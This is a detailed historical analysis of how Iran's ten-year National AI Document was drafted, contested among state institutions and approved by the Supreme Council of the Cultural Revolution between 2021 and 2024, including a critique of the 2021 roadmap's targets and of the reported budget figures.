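# How Iran's National Artificial Intelligence Document was drafted and approved, 2021–2024

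## The institutions involved and the draft roadmap of 2021

Iran's National AI Document is a ten-year state policy for artificial intelligence. The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution (SCCR), which the president chairs, sent it to ministries and other state bodies on 20 July 2024. The council's official text, *سند ملی هوش مصنوعی جمهوری اسلامی ایران* (2024), sets the goal of placing Iran among the world's ten leading AI countries by the Iranian year 1412 (March 2033 to March 2034).

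The first draft of a national AI policy came from a different office, a research institute of the Communications Ministry, about three years earlier. At least half a dozen Iranian institutions have some claim to make policy on a subject like AI, based on different kinds of authority.

### Who makes technology policy

Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, created the SCCR by decree in December 1984. It replaced the Cultural Revolution Headquarters, which had closed, purged and reopened the universities after the 1979 revolution. The council's role in AI strategy grew out of its role in the universities. It began by deciding what students could study and who could teach them, then came to regard itself as the highest policy body for research as well as for culture and education, and its work on research policy led it into technology policy.

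The council has 28 seats. The president chairs it, with the speaker of parliament and the chief justice as deputies. The ministers of culture, science and education sit on it, as do the heads of the state broadcaster and the Islamic propagation organisation. Most of the remaining members are clerics and academics whom the supreme leader appoints personally. A new president therefore becomes chair and brings in a few ministers, but most members stay the same.

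Iran's constitution gives lawmaking to the Majlis, the parliament, and does not mention the SCCR. The council's authority comes from Khomeini's decree and from his instruction that nobody should overrule what it approves. State bodies treat its decisions as equal to law, and only the supreme leader can set them aside. Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), a study by an American threat-intelligence company, describes the council as answering to the supreme leader alone. Parliament's research centre includes the National AI Document in its online database of laws, though the Majlis never voted on it. The SCCR cannot allocate state money, because the Majlis passes the budget as an ordinary law, so the council can order a programme that does not yet have funding.

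Two parts of the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution (SCCR) matter for the Document. The secretariat in Tehran prepares texts for the members, publishes what they approve and follows up afterwards. Abdol Hossein Khosrow Panah has been secretary since January 2023. The Designated Council (Shora-ye Mo'ayyan) is a smaller body that can approve a text in the SCCR's place when the full council delegates the power to it. The Document passed this way, and the SCCR attributes the approval to session 483 of the Designated Council, acting on a delegation from session 901 of the full council. The high session number suggests that the Designated Council is a standing body that does much of the SCCR's routine work, not a committee created for AI.

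The two main offices on the government's side are the Vice Presidency for Science, Technology and Knowledge-Based Economy and the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. The vice presidency sits directly under the president, funds technology companies and runs a "headquarters" for each field it wants to promote. According to Recorded Future, it oversees the government's effort to write and carry out an AI strategy. The ministry has the networks, the data centres and a research arm, the ICT Research Institute, which wrote the 2021 draft. The institute still goes by ITRC, the initials of its older name, Iran Telecommunication Research Center.

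Ali Khamenei, Khomeini's successor as supreme leader, created the Supreme Council of Cyberspace in 2012 to set internet policy. The president also chairs this council, and its executive arm is the National Center for Cyberspace. Because AI depends on data and networks, the cyberspace council can claim it as internet policy as easily as the SCCR can claim it as science. There is no settled rule for deciding between the two councils when the president chairs both and both trace their authority to a supreme leader.

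The Majlis can legislate on AI at any time without the SCCR's consent. In practice, the SCCR has at times simply informed the Majlis of its decisions. When the council issued its master plan for science in 2011, the Majlis was among the bodies that received a copy for implementation. The covering letter of the AI Document lists more recipients, including the armed forces' general staff, the intelligence ministry and the management of the seminaries, but not the Majlis.

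Recorded Future cites a July 2023 article by Iranian researchers in the *Journal of Science & Technology Policy*, which has ties to a state institute for science policy. The article found "still no relative consensus among actors for dividing tasks and missions", although the first draft roadmap had proposed a division nearly two years earlier.

### From draft to notification

A "national document" (*sanad-e melli*) is a type of text in Iran with a usual form and route to approval. Nanotechnology, aerospace and several medical fields have one. The later documents derive from the *سند نقشه جامع علمي كشور* (Comprehensive Scientific Map, 2011), a general plan for Iranian science issued by the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution. The full council reviewed the plan in sixteen sessions between May 2010 and January 2011. It then sent the text to its secretariat, the Vice Presidency for Science,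 the ministries of science, health and education, and the Majlis.

The stem-cell document of October 2013 is a good specimen of what came after. In the preamble to the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution's *سند ملی علوم و فناوری های سلول های بنيادی* (2013), the council first cites the clause in chapter five of the Scientific Map that provides for such a document. It then names the body that settled the final wording, a steering council in charge of carrying out the Map. Last comes the approval by the SCCR itself. (The printed preamble has the same session number, 737, and the same date for both bodies, which is probably a copying slip.)

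In rough outline, specialists in a ministry, a university or one of the Vice Presidency's headquarters write a draft, and a committee under the SCCR reworks it and agrees on a final version. The full council approves that version, and the council's office then sends a numbered, dated letter to a list of named bodies "for implementation". This last step, called *eblagh* (notification), turns the approved text into an instruction to particular offices. The letters of 2011 and 2024 use nearly the same formula.

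The AI Document also has nearly the same layout as the stem-cell document. Both open with an introduction, followed by one article each on definitions, values and the vision, in that order. Anyone seeking SCCR approval for an AI policy in 2021 knew fairly well what the finished document should look like.

The AI Document departed from the usual route in one respect. The stem-cell preamble is based on the Scientific Map, but the AI preamble is based on two single articles, one-clause decisions that the SCCR passed specially, and the Designated Council gave the final approval. A draft from 2021 had no clause in the Map to support it and no order from the council to write it, and it could not count on approval.

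### Khamenei's call of November 2021

On 17 November 2021 Khamenei received a group of young scientists and prize students in Tehran, though the meeting was not about AI. *Iran's Leader* (2021), a report on the meeting by the state English-language broadcaster Press TV, led with a warning about "soft wars", in which colonial powers supposedly make nations forget their own talent to plunder them more easily.

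Khamenei gave AI as an example of where that talent should go. In the passage Recorded Future quotes, he called it "an important and futuristic issue" that would play a part in how the world is run, and urged Iran to become one of the top ten countries in the field. The quoted passage includes no deadline or measure for that goal.

The lack of a specified measure matters because Iran's distance from tenth place depends heavily on what is counted. In the introduction to the Document, the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution counts Iran among the leading countries for scientific papers on AI. Iran does much worse on measures of institutions and readiness, several of which Recorded Future collected from 2024. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranked Iran 91st for government readiness to use AI, and Stanford University's tool for comparing AI activity across 36 leading countries did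 not include Iran. A country could plausibly reach the top ten in published papers and stay outside the top fifty on most other measures, so an official who wanted an easy way to meet the leader's demand could choose to count papers.

The sentence still had consequences, because a remark by the supreme leader gives any office that wants to act a justification for acting and for taking charge. The SCCR used this kind of justification in 2024, when it cited Khamenei's words to "elites" about AI as part of the case for the Document.

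### When ITRC finished the roadmap

The cover of ITRC's "Draft National AI Development Roadmap" is dated Mehr 1400, the Iranian month that ran from 23 September to 22 October 2021. But the text quotes a speech Khamenei gave on 17 November, so the published version must have been finished at least 26 days after that month ended.

The latest possible completion date is harder to establish. Recorded Future writes that Iran made the policies behind the roadmap public in 2022, and it cites a Mehr News Agency report for the targets. Mehr appears to number its stories in sequence, and that report's number is about 27,000 lower than that of a Mehr story from 6 March 2022. If Mehr's reporters used the same version of the roadmap, ITRC finished it between mid-November 2021 and the first weeks of 2022.

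The cover date suggests that work on the roadmap began before Khamenei's speech. Recorded Future presents the speech as the trigger, saying that Iran "subsequently began creating a national AI roadmap". But ITRC's staff had reviewed the AI strategies of 23 countries, which was probably too much work to start in late November and finish by the turn of the year. More likely, they had a nearly complete draft in the early autumn and added the quotation after the supreme leader set a national goal in their field. Some of the roadmap's numbers may therefore be older than the goal they are supposed to serve.

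### How ITRC built it

The drafters combined a template from the World Economic Forum with Iran's own procedure for technology documents. The Forum, the Swiss foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting, offers the template to governments as a general method for writing a national AI strategy. Iran's procedure starts with a vision, then moves to policies and finally to projects. The drafters used the review of 23 foreign strategies for comparison.

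The two formats are a slightly awkward fit. The international template suits a government that wants to pick priorities and assign them to ministries, while the Iranian form requires an opening statement of values. The SCCR takes that statement seriously, and the introduction to the Document it eventually approved starts with monotheism, justice and the "new Islamic civilisation" before turning to technology. A draft based on the international template was therefore going to need rewriting before the council would approve it, however good its technical content was.

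The roadmap's vision was for Iran to reach the top ten by 1410 (March 2031 to March 2032). Under this vision, it lists 14 macro policies, 47 micro-policies, 39 general actions and 155 projects and activities. A study by Recorded Future gives the same counts, which is useful because some Persian digits in the stored copy of the roadmap are garbled. The company worked from Iranian press reports of the same roadmap, so its figures are not an independent check and confirm only the digits. Elsewhere, the study counts fifteen policies behind the roadmap without explaining the difference. A late addition or a different way of counting could explain it.

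The plan had 47 micro-policies but only 39 actions, so some actions had to serve several policies, or some policies had no action. The actions were divided into 155 projects, about four each. A ministry could budget for that many projects but could hardly rank them by priority, which the goal of reaching the top ten within ten years required.

In Recorded Future's summary, the main theme of the policies is cooperation between research centres, universities and private companies. One policy was to help companies use academic plans, and another was to raise companies' trust in academics. Recorded Future's analysts infer that there was a rift between industry and the universities, which seems fair, since the second policy would be unnecessary if companies already trusted academics. Other policies called for more cooperation with foreign academic centres, which is difficult under sanctions.

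### The targets

The roadmap has five headline targets for the end of the period:

- 80% of AI research should serve the country's needs.
- AI adoption in government and industry should reach 45%.
- AI should account for 12% of gross domestic product (GDP).
- Investment in AI should come to $8 billion.
- Iran should have trained 600,000 AI experts.

The research target belongs with the policies on universities and industry. Iranian academics publish a lot on AI, and the drafters wanted that work to be useful within Iran. Because the target is a share of research (80%), a ministry could reach it without adding any useful projects, by ceasing to fund research that does not qualify. An official must also decide what the country's needs are, and grant applicants can learn to describe their work in those terms.

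The unit of the 45 per cent adoption figure is unclear. It could be a share of organisations, factories, public services or working processes, and these would give very different results. Under the loosest definition, a bank with one chatbot on its website has "adopted" AI. Recorded Future's version is "use of 45 percent of AI in industries", which is no clearer and leaves out government use.

Iran's GDP was about $400 billion a year in the early 2020s, so the GDP target of 12% amounts to about $48 billion a year. The investment target is $8 billion in total, or about $800 million a year (0.2% of GDP) if Iran spreads it over a decade. Each dollar invested would therefore have to produce about six dollars of output annually.

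The roadmap's $8 billion investment target is small for an AI sector meant to produce 12% of GDP, or about $48 billion a year. As a rule of thumb, a country has about three dollars of capital (buildings, machines, software) for every dollar it produces in a year. At that ratio, the sector would need roughly $144 billion of capital, eighteen times the target. Software needs less capital than heavy industry, but even at one dollar of capital per dollar of output, the sector would need six times the target. Economic growth would widen the gap, since the target is fixed while 12% of GDP would rise to about $71 billion after ten years of 4% annual growth.

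A more charitable reading is that the 12% measures the value AI adds across the whole economy, including oil, farming and banking, rather than the size of an AI industry. The $8 billion would then be seed money on top of what companies spend themselves. This is probably closer to what the drafters meant. But if 45% of the economy uses AI, as the adoption target requires, and AI accounts for 12% of GDP, then AI is responsible for about 27% of what the adopters produce (12 divided by 45). That is a very large effect to expect from ten years of adoption in a country with restricted access to advanced chips.

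The target of training 600,000 experts in ten years, or 60,000 a year, is no easier to reconcile with the other figures. If these experts alone produced the $48 billion, each would account for $80,000 a year, close to five times what an average Iranian worker produces. If the $8 billion had to cover their training as well as computers, data centres and research, it would amount to a one-time sum of about $13,000 per expert.

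Even if the GDP estimate were halved or doubled, the targets would still be inconsistent with one another. They look like separate ambitions, perhaps collected from different foreign strategies, that nobody tested together in a single model. Recorded Future cites a *Tehran Times* figure of about $100 million for developing AI operators in the year from March 2024, a rate at which spending $8 billion would take eighty years. It also warns that Iranian AI budgets are opaque and that the reports conflict.

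### Who was to be in charge

The roadmap gave the leading role to the Communications Ministry, as might be expected, since the ministry's own institute, ITRC, had written it. There was also a case for the choice, because the ministry ran the infrastructure that AI needs, and ITRC had reviewed 23 other countries' plans when no other Iranian office had a comparable draft.

But a ministry institute cannot bind anyone outside the ministry, so a higher body would have had to approve the roadmap before it could direct universities, hospitals or the armed forces. Each candidate had its own interest in the subject. The Vice Presidency for Science already considered new technologies its responsibility. The SCCR could approve a national document, but it had not asked for this one, and approving it as written would have given a minister control of the field. The roadmap therefore stayed a draft, and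 other offices began writing their own. An expert later listed three competing texts for Iran Daily: one from the Communications Ministry and the National Center for Cyberspace, one from the SCCR, and one still in progress at a new AI center.

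## The Raisi government and the Council's drafting work, 2022 to May 2024

No public record shows that anyone rejected the 2021 roadmap, or that the cabinet or either of the two supreme councils voted on it. It seems to have gradually lost its chance of approval as other offices received their own orders to write such a document.

The roadmap's timing was also awkward. The date on its cover is about two months after Ebrahim Raisi succeeded Hassan Rouhani as president in August 2021. Mohammad Hadi Bokaei, the head of ITRC's AI centre, told Farhikhtegan (2024), a Tehran daily owned by Islamic Azad University, that the centre opened in the Iranian year 1399 (March 2020 to March 2021). ITRC therefore probably began the work under Rouhani's ministers and finished it under Raisi's, who had not asked for it. This is a guess from the dates, but it would help explain why no minister took the text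 to a higher body.

In September 2022 the SCCR set up a specialised commission on AI. Recorded Future lists the commission's members as officials from every branch of the armed forces, the General Staff, Khamenei's office, the intelligence ministry and the ministry of higher education. The list does not include the Communications Ministry or the Vice Presidency for Science. If the list is complete, the SCCR began its own work on AI without the Communications Ministry, whose institute had already written a plan.

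The SCCR's drafters don't seem to have built on that plan either. In July 2024 Farhikhtegan printed the indicators from the SCCR's text, and they don't include any of ITRC's targets for AI's share of GDP, adoption or the number of trained experts. The drafters had chosen other measures, such as Iran's rank by citations and the number of Iranian AI platforms with more than 200 million users.

### Three drafts of one document

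Iran Daily's list of three rival texts comes from Somali's (2024) interview with Mohammad Reza Hasani Ahangar, president of Imam Hussein University, in *Iran targets top five global AI ranking*. The university is affiliated with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Hasani Ahangar said the communications minister had promised to present the final version of the text prepared with the National Center for Cyberspace. The SCCR already had its document, while the new National AI Center was still writing its own.

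Each of these texts had some official backing, so ending the duplication would have required taking an assignment away from at least one body. In a report of 4 December 2023, Farhikhtegan described the SCCR as one of the first bodies to take up AI and said its only task in the field was to write a national document. The Seventh Development Plan, a five-year plan then before the Majlis, gave the same job to the Communications Ministry and the Supreme Council of Cyberspace. The newspaper also said that the Vice Presidency for Science was in charge of writing and issuing the document.

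The assignment helped the Communications Ministry protect work that ITRC was already doing. According to Bokaei, this work included the Simorgh supercomputer, built with Amirkabir University, as well as technical standards, a laboratory for testing AI products and advice to state bodies on their AI projects. A document that gave these functions to a new organisation would have left ITRC with much less to do. In July 2024, Bokaei argued that the new National AI Organization should distribute money to companies and universities and stay out of executive work. One of his reasons was that a single organisation holding all the resources would be an easy target for sanctions. The argument is reasonable, and it also suits ITRC's interests.

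If the SCCR's text became the national document, AI would officially be treated as a matter of science and culture policy, and the National Center for Cyberspace would have to argue case by case for a role in AI policy.

The SCCR stood to lose its position as the body that issues national documents on technology, though it had no computers or laboratories at stake. Approving its own text would protect that position and let it decide which values the policy rested on.

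The National AI Center had the most at stake because it was temporary. Creating an organisation under the presidency takes a long series of legal steps, and Farhikhtegan reported that the center operated in the meantime and prepared for the approval of its successor. It needed a national document that provided for a permanent body, because one that left AI with the Communications Ministry could have ended the center.

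Hasani Ahangar had a stake in this contest. He sat on the National Steering Council that oversaw the center, and he spoke of "our comprehensive roadmap" when listing the subjects it would cover, including legal infrastructure, hardware, algorithm standards and language models. He told Somali that Iran needed a comprehensive document because each existing one took up the subject from one angle. This argument also supported his own side's draft. He also complained that Iran had plenty of maps and documents but had not settled which institutions and universities would do what, a criticism that is harder to attribute to self-interest.

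Iran Daily published the interview on 23 June 2024, five days after the SCCR had approved the outline of its own text, yet Hasani Ahangar still described the comprehensive document as something to be drafted. The interview may have taken place before the approval. Otherwise, a member of the steering council either did not know or did not accept that the contest was over.

### The decisions of late 2023

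On 7 November 2023 the SCCR passed the single article "Finalization and Approval of the National AI Document". According to Mehr News Agency's *Iran National AI Org. inaugurated in Tehran* (2024), the decision directed the science and technology headquarters of the SCCR's own secretariat to prepare the text in cooperation with ministries and other interested agencies, drawing on the expertise of universities and research institutes.

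The word "finalization" suggests that the secretariat already had a draft. One of the indicators in Farhikhtegan measures the sales of AI companies at constant prices of the year 1401, which ended in March 2023. Statisticians usually take a recent complete year as their base, so the drafters probably wrote that line between the spring of 2023 and the spring of 2024. This timing is consistent with a draft existing in November but doesn't prove it.

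Raisi acted separately less than four weeks later. Recorded Future dates his executive order creating a National Steering Committee and a National AI Center to 3 December 2023. Farhikhtegan, in its issue of 4 December, reported the order as the previous day's news. (The Persian word *shora* in the steering body's name usually becomes "council" in English, so the committee and the council are the same body.)

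Mehr News Agency gives a third date, reporting that Raisi communicated the single article on 29 December. This was separate from his order of 3 December, in which he used his powers as president to tell the Vice Presidency for Science to set up two bodies. He signed the communication as chairman of the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution (SCCR), passing on a decision the council had already taken about who should write a document. Mehr gives the decision's title and drafting instructions, and neither matches the order. In the SCCR's official text of the Document, the preamble cites the single article of 7 November as part of its authority and does not mention the 3 December order.

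The council made its decision on 7 November, the president issued his order on 3 December, and the council's decision was notified later that month. The exact day of the notification is less certain. Iranian offices do not normally send out letters on Fridays, the day of rest, and 29 December 2023 was a Friday. A translator may have turned 29 Azar (Wednesday 20 December) into 29 December.

The SCCR did not formally tell the other candidates that it had chosen an author until six or seven weeks after the vote. This delay may explain why Farhikhtegan still reported, four weeks after the vote, that the Vice Presidency was responsible for the document. The newspaper also welcomed the steering council as the end of duplicated work, although at least three offices then believed they were writing the national policy.

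Later accounts gave Raisi too much credit for the strategy. Iran Daily's *Iran launches National AI Organization*, which covers the July 2024 inauguration, traces the national AI strategy to a proposal he made in December 2023. It omits the council's November 2023 decision, its 2022 commission and all of ITRC's work. Raisi chaired the SCCR when it passed the single article, so he can claim some credit for the Document, but the strategy predated his order.

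### The Vice Presidency's headquarters and the National AI Center

The Vice Presidency for Science had announced a headquarters for AI technologies in Tir (late June to late July 2023) and launched it in Shahrivar (late August to late September), with Reshad Hosseini as secretary. Recorded Future calls it the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Headquarters and mentions Hosseini's appointment directly after the December order, as if Raisi had made both decisions together. The dates in Farhikhtegan put the appointment about three months before the order.

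Hosseini's job was to promote the technology, and it also involved planning. The headquarters was to write a "technology development roadmap" and intended to compile an atlas of Iranian AI. A fourth office was thus preparing a plan for the underlying technology while three others worked on the national document. In Tir the Vice Presidency had also talked about six technology hubs and a national AI laboratory, but as of December the newspaper had heard nothing about their opening.

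The order of 3 December gave the Vice Presidency a stronger position. The president or the vice president for science, Ruhollah Dehghani Firouzabadi, would chair the steering council, and the head of the National AI Center would be its secretary. The other members were:

- the ministers of communications, science, health, industry, economy and defence;
- the heads of the state planning and budget organisation, the civil service organisation and the Innovation and Prosperity Fund, which finances technology companies;
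- the secretary of the SCCR;
- two individuals, whom the council's secretary would propose and the president appoint.

The state's budget chief had a seat, which the SCCR could not offer when it did its own drafting. The Communications Ministry had one of the fourteen votes, and the National Center for Cyberspace, its partner in the rival draft, had none. The list includes no seat for a university president, so Hasani Ahangar presumably held one of the two individual seats.

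The center's main task was to build shared infrastructure for AI, including powerful processors, storage and cloud computing, and to run large projects. Bokaei estimated that Iran had perhaps fewer than 100 to 200 Nvidia A100 processors, and that OpenAI used about 25,000 to train GPT-4. Even 200 would be less than a hundredth of that number, so the center would have had very few processors to pool.

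None of this gave the center authority over the Document's text. The Vice Presidency could set up bodies, plan infrastructure and prepare material, and it was an obvious partner for the secretariat under the single article. Public sources don't show which passages the Vice Presidency wrote, or whether the center's unfinished draft reached the secretariat.

### The finalization commission

The SCCR gave the last stage of the drafting to a commission under Saeed Reza Ameli, a professor of communications at the University of Tehran who had been the SCCR's secretary before Khosrow Panah. Farhikhtegan gives his title as head of the commission for finalizing the National AI Document.

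Very little else about this commission is public. There is no published list of members, no minutes, no schedule of meetings and no record of whom it consulted. No public document connects it to the specialised commission of September 2022. If that earlier body supplied the later commission's members, the armed forces and the intelligence ministry had a large part in the final text.

The single article called for universities to help. Within weeks, in December 2023, Farhikhtegan complained that universities had played little part in drafting the AI documents, despite all their researchers, and that all the institutional representatives involved came from government bodies. It asked how much these representatives knew about AI, and it wanted private companies involved as well. A university owns the newspaper, which therefore had a reason to press the point. The complaint came too early to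 cover what Ameli's commission did in 2024, but no published list of contributors contradicts its account of the work up to then.

Ameli's examples raise doubts about the commission's research. In the July interview he said, wrongly, that the Netherlands had put 50 per cent of its public resources into the digital field in 2005 and had created the first ministry of the internet. The reporter may have garbled a remark, or Ameli may have been speaking loosely, and one interview is weak evidence about months of committee work. But there is no sign that the commission did a study equivalent to ITRC's comparison of 23 national strategies.

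The commission's drafts are not public either, though Farhikhtegan seems to have had one. On 2 July 2024, eighteen days before the notification, it printed a version of the vision statement that differs from the official one. In the newspaper's version, Iran has an AI ecosystem based on "principles and values" and uses the technology to achieve the greatest productivity. In the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution's official text, the values are Islamic, the purpose is to establish the components of the "new Islamic civilisation", and the result is the greatest progress. The official text also adds security and health to the list of benefits.

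The newspaper was more likely working from an earlier draft than misquoting the final one, because a journalist might have dropped a few phrases but would hardly have replaced "progress" with "productivity". If so, someone made the vision more religious and added security to it late in the process, while the seven main goals kept the same subjects in the same order. There is no record of who asked for the changes or whether anyone objected, and the commission's other disagreements are similarly undocumented. The only dispute that reached the press was over whether a new organisation should hold the money and run projects itself, and it came from Bokaei, who was speaking for ITRC.

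### Raisi's death

Raisi died in a helicopter crash on 19 May 2024, before the SCCR's session 901, at which the members were to decide on the AI plans. Farhikhtegan reports that his death delayed the session by a month. It took place on 18 June.

Counting back a month from 18 June 2024 gives a rough date for the meeting as originally planned. That day was a Tuesday, as was 7 November 2023. If the council kept to Tuesdays, its members were probably due to meet on 21 May, two days after the crash. In that case, the secretariat must have had a text it was willing to show them by mid-May, about six months after the single article. After Raisi's death, the chair passed to Mohammad Mokhber, the interim president, who had to organise an election before the end of June.

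## Approval and notification, June and July 2024

Mokhber chaired the SCCR's session 901 on 18 June 2024, at which the council passed a single article titled "Formation of the National Steering Council and Establishment of the National AI Organization". The article created the two bodies that would carry out the National AI Document, although the Document itself had not yet been approved. It delegated that approval to the Designated Council, the SCCR's smaller standing body.

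Raisi's order of December 2023 had set up forerunners of both bodies, a steering council and the National AI Center. The next president could have withdrawn that order on his own. An SCCR decision is harder to undo because the president is only one member of the SCCR, so the single article made much the same arrangement more secure ten days before an election. According to Mehr News Agency, the new steering council would consist of ministers, heads of relevant institutions and some individuals, which is roughly the membership Raisi had chosen.

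No reason for the delegation has been published, but timing is a likely one. Raisi's death had delayed the council by a month, the wording apparently still needed work, and a new president would become its chair within weeks. The delegation may also have been ordinary procedure, since the Designated Council handles so much of the SCCR's business.

### The June press reports

The next morning, *Iran approves general articles of AI Document* (2024), a short item on the Iranian economic news site EghtesadOnline, cited Mehr as reporting that the council had approved the Document's "general articles". An English reader would naturally take this to mean that only some of the articles had passed.

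The phrase is almost certainly a translation of *kolliyat*, the word Farhikhtegan (2024) used for what the council approved, which means the outline or general principles of a text. Iranian bodies often vote on a text in two stages, first on its purpose and outline and then on its details, as the Majlis does with bills. On 18 June the SCCR completed the first stage for the whole Document and left the second to the Designated Council. The June reports were therefore correct, though badly translated.

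The news reports were less reliable on which text had passed. EghtesadOnline described a document "founding" the organization and the strategic council, which fits the single article, but then turned to the top-ten goal, which belongs to the Document. Mehr still treated the two texts as one in July. TV BRICS, a Russian media network that partners with Mehr, announced the organization's opening in *Iran opens national artificial intelligence organisation* but then wrote that one "will be established", probably because someone had reused a sentence from June.

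The sources also disagree about the day of the meeting. EghtesadOnline put it on Wednesday 19 June, and Farhikhtegan gave the same date in the Iranian calendar, 30 Khordad. The official text of the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution twice gives the date as 29 Khordad, which was Tuesday 18 June.

EghtesadOnline posted its item at 11:21 on the Wednesday morning. For its date for the session to be right, the council would have had to meet, vote and inform the press, and Mehr would have had to publish, all before then. More likely, the council met on Tuesday and reporters mistook the day of the announcement, Wednesday, for the day of the session.

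### Session 483 and the letter of 20 July

The Designated Council approved the Document at its 483rd session. Neither the official text nor press coverage from those weeks gives the session's date, but it must have taken place between 18 June and 20 July.

The final approval more likely came late in that period. In Farhikhtegan's 2 July issue, Ameli, the head of the finalization commission, said that the full council had approved the outline at its previous session, but he did not mention the Designated Council. If the Designated Council had already passed his text, he would presumably have known and said so. The newspaper's version of the vision statement is less religious than the official one, which also suggests that the wording had not yet been settled. If so, the final approval came shortly before or after the second round of the presidential election on 5 July.

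The notification is letter no. 1403/7816, dated 30 Tir 1403 (20 July 2024). The line under its title gives session 901, on 18 June, as the session that approved the Document, while the paragraph below gives session 483. Both can be formally correct, because the Designated Council was using the full council's power. But a catalogue that copies only the first line will date the approval to 18 June, when the members had accepted only an outline.

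The letter went to the presidency, the cabinet and eight ministries by name, among other bodies. The recipients included the National Center for Cyberspace, which had worked on a rival draft, and the National AI Organization, which Mokhber had opened eleven days earlier. The state planning and budget organisation was not on the list, although its head had a seat on Raisi's steering council. The ministries of education, agriculture and energy were also missing, although the Document's priorities include virtual teachers, smart farms and computer models of the energy system. Their ministers formally received the text as members of the cabinet, but the ministries were not singled out as having work to do.

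### What the drafting produced

The Document has seven articles. The first three follow the usual form, and the third adds goals and indicators to the vision. Article 5 covers strategies and actions, and Article 7 covers the National AI Organization. Ameli counted seven goals, seven strategies and nearly fifty actions, and said the text was due for an update after five years.

Several of the 11 value principles in Article 2 would fit in almost any country's AI strategy, including those on privacy and data security, human dignity and health, and avoiding social isolation. One is against people using AI to dominate other people, and against AI dominating people. Others are specific to the Islamic Republic. The first principle requires AI policy to strengthen an Islamic way of life and avoid directions that lead to corruption, and another calls for dealing "smartly" with the great powers to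 break monopolies. The definition of AI ethics lists familiar items such as fairness, transparency and explainability, but it bases them on Islamic values and includes alignment with the norms of Islamic society.

The seven goals cover skilled people, infrastructure, research, innovation, economic competitiveness, international cooperation and the quality of government. Most are broad, but two are fairly specific. The infrastructure goal includes large Iranian-built multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. The research goal is to make Iran the AI research hub of south-west Asia and an international authority in at least one branch of the field, a much more modest aim than a place in the world's top ten.

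Article 3 sets five-year target values for the indicators, on the grounds that AI changes too fast for ten-year figures. The copy of the official text in circulation breaks off just before the table, so it omits the values. On 2 July, Farhikhtegan printed a list of just over twenty indicators without their values, and the Designated Council may have changed the list afterwards.

Some of the indicators in that list, such as the number of university places in AI, are easy to measure and within the state's control, but others are not, such as the number of Iranian AI platforms with more than 200 million users. Iran has about 90 million people, so even if all of them joined, a platform would need about 110 million users abroad, and sanctions make it hard for Iranian companies to sell abroad. The only indicator of "effectiveness" is Iran's position in an index of government readiness for AI, presumably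 the one published by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy.

The drafters also chose twenty priority applications, ten on an A list and ten on a B list. In the newspaper's version, the A list includes personalised teaching, a doctor's assistant, translation, chatbots, self-driving vehicles and public-opinion polling. It also includes a system for monitoring whether public figures observe Islamic ethics, including honesty and respect for others' privacy. Drug discovery and the detection of deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio) are on the B list. None of the twenty is openly military, but the introduction names defence, security and policing as areas for AI. The armed forces' general staff also received the text.

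The two ranked lists improve on the 2021 roadmap, whose 155 projects had no workable order. But Ameli weakened the ranking in his interview, in a way that would make it less helpful to a ministry short of money. He said the logic of AI is not linear, so the state need not finish priority A before starting priority B and could pursue all the priorities at once if it had the capacity.

The main differences from the roadmap are these:

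| | 2021 roadmap | National AI Document |
|---|---|---|
| Year for reaching the top ten | 1410 (2031–32) | 1412 (2033–34) |
| Numerical targets | Five headline figures for the end of the period | Values for a set of indicators over five years |
| Lead body | Communications Ministry | National AI Organization, under the president |
| Religious content | None in the headline targets | In the introduction, definitions, principles and vision |

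The later target year probably just reflects when each group started work. ITRC dated its draft 1400 and allowed ten years. The SCCR ordered the completion of its own text in 1402 and also allowed ten years. After the two-year delay, the drafters moved the deadline instead of shortening the time available.

Several of the 2021 targets have a rough counterpart among the indicators. The roadmap set a target of 600,000 experts, while the indicators cover university places and the share of workers with AI training. The roadmap also required 80% of research to serve national needs. The new list instead measures growth in research contracts requested by clients, which is a better measure because a client who pays for research probably needs it. The new list omits the share of GDP, the least plausible number in the roadmap.

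Changing the lead body had the greatest practical effect. ITRC's ministry had been running the policy, but it was now one of eight ministries on the distribution list for the notification. Iran Daily reports that the ministry would still coordinate with the new organization to make data ready for use.

### The launch and the "$5 billion" budget

Mokhber inaugurated the National AI Organization on Tuesday 9 July 2024, with Vice President Dehghani Firouzabadi present. Masoud Pezeshkian had won the presidential election four days earlier and would take office at the end of the month. The outgoing government therefore carried out the launch, although Recorded Future mentions it in a passage on how Pezeshkian's administration continued Iran's AI strategy.

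The organization opened 11 days before the SCCR notified the Document it was supposed to implement. Its legal basis was the single article of June, so the early opening was not irregular, but the organization started without an instruction for other offices to work with it.

Iran Daily reported that the organization would have "a budget of around $5 billion". The other reported figure is 5,000 billion tomans (the toman is the everyday unit of Iranian money, worth ten rials). Comparing the two requires an exchange rate, and Iran had several in 2024. In another story on the same printed page of Iran Daily for 11 July, the head of a state-backed club for young researchers complains that only $603,000 of the previous year's $1.724 million budget had arrived. Those amounts match the round sums of 35 billion and 100 billion tomans converted at 58,000 tomans to the dollar, so the newspaper was almost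 certainly using that rate.

At the same rate, 5,000 billion tomans is about $86 million. A budget of $5 billion would be 290,000 billion tomans, or 58 times as much.

The smaller figure, $86 million, is much more likely to be right. It is close to the *Tehran Times* figure of about $100 million for AI in the year from March 2024. Five billion dollars was more than 1% of Iran's GDP and well over half of what the 2021 roadmap had wanted the country to invest in a decade. A writer could also easily get $5 billion by mistake, by dropping "thousand" from "five thousand billion" and supplying the wrong currency.

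One point in favour of the dollar figure is that Mokhber said the money would come with support from the National Development Fund. The fund saves part of Iran's oil income and holds much of it in foreign currency, so a budget in dollars would not have been strange. But in the words Iran Daily quotes, he promised only "sufficient resources", without an amount, and as a caretaker with three weeks left in office, he could not do much to make the fund pay.

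The $86 million was an announced figure, and Iranian state bodies do not always receive their full budget allocation. The young researchers' club, for example, received 35% of its allocation. At that rate, the AI organization would have received about $30 million.

### Ameli and Bokaei on the organization

A week before the launch, Farhikhtegan printed interviews with two men who disagreed about the organization's purpose. Ameli defended the SCCR's text, while Bokaei represented ITRC, whose plan the Document had replaced.

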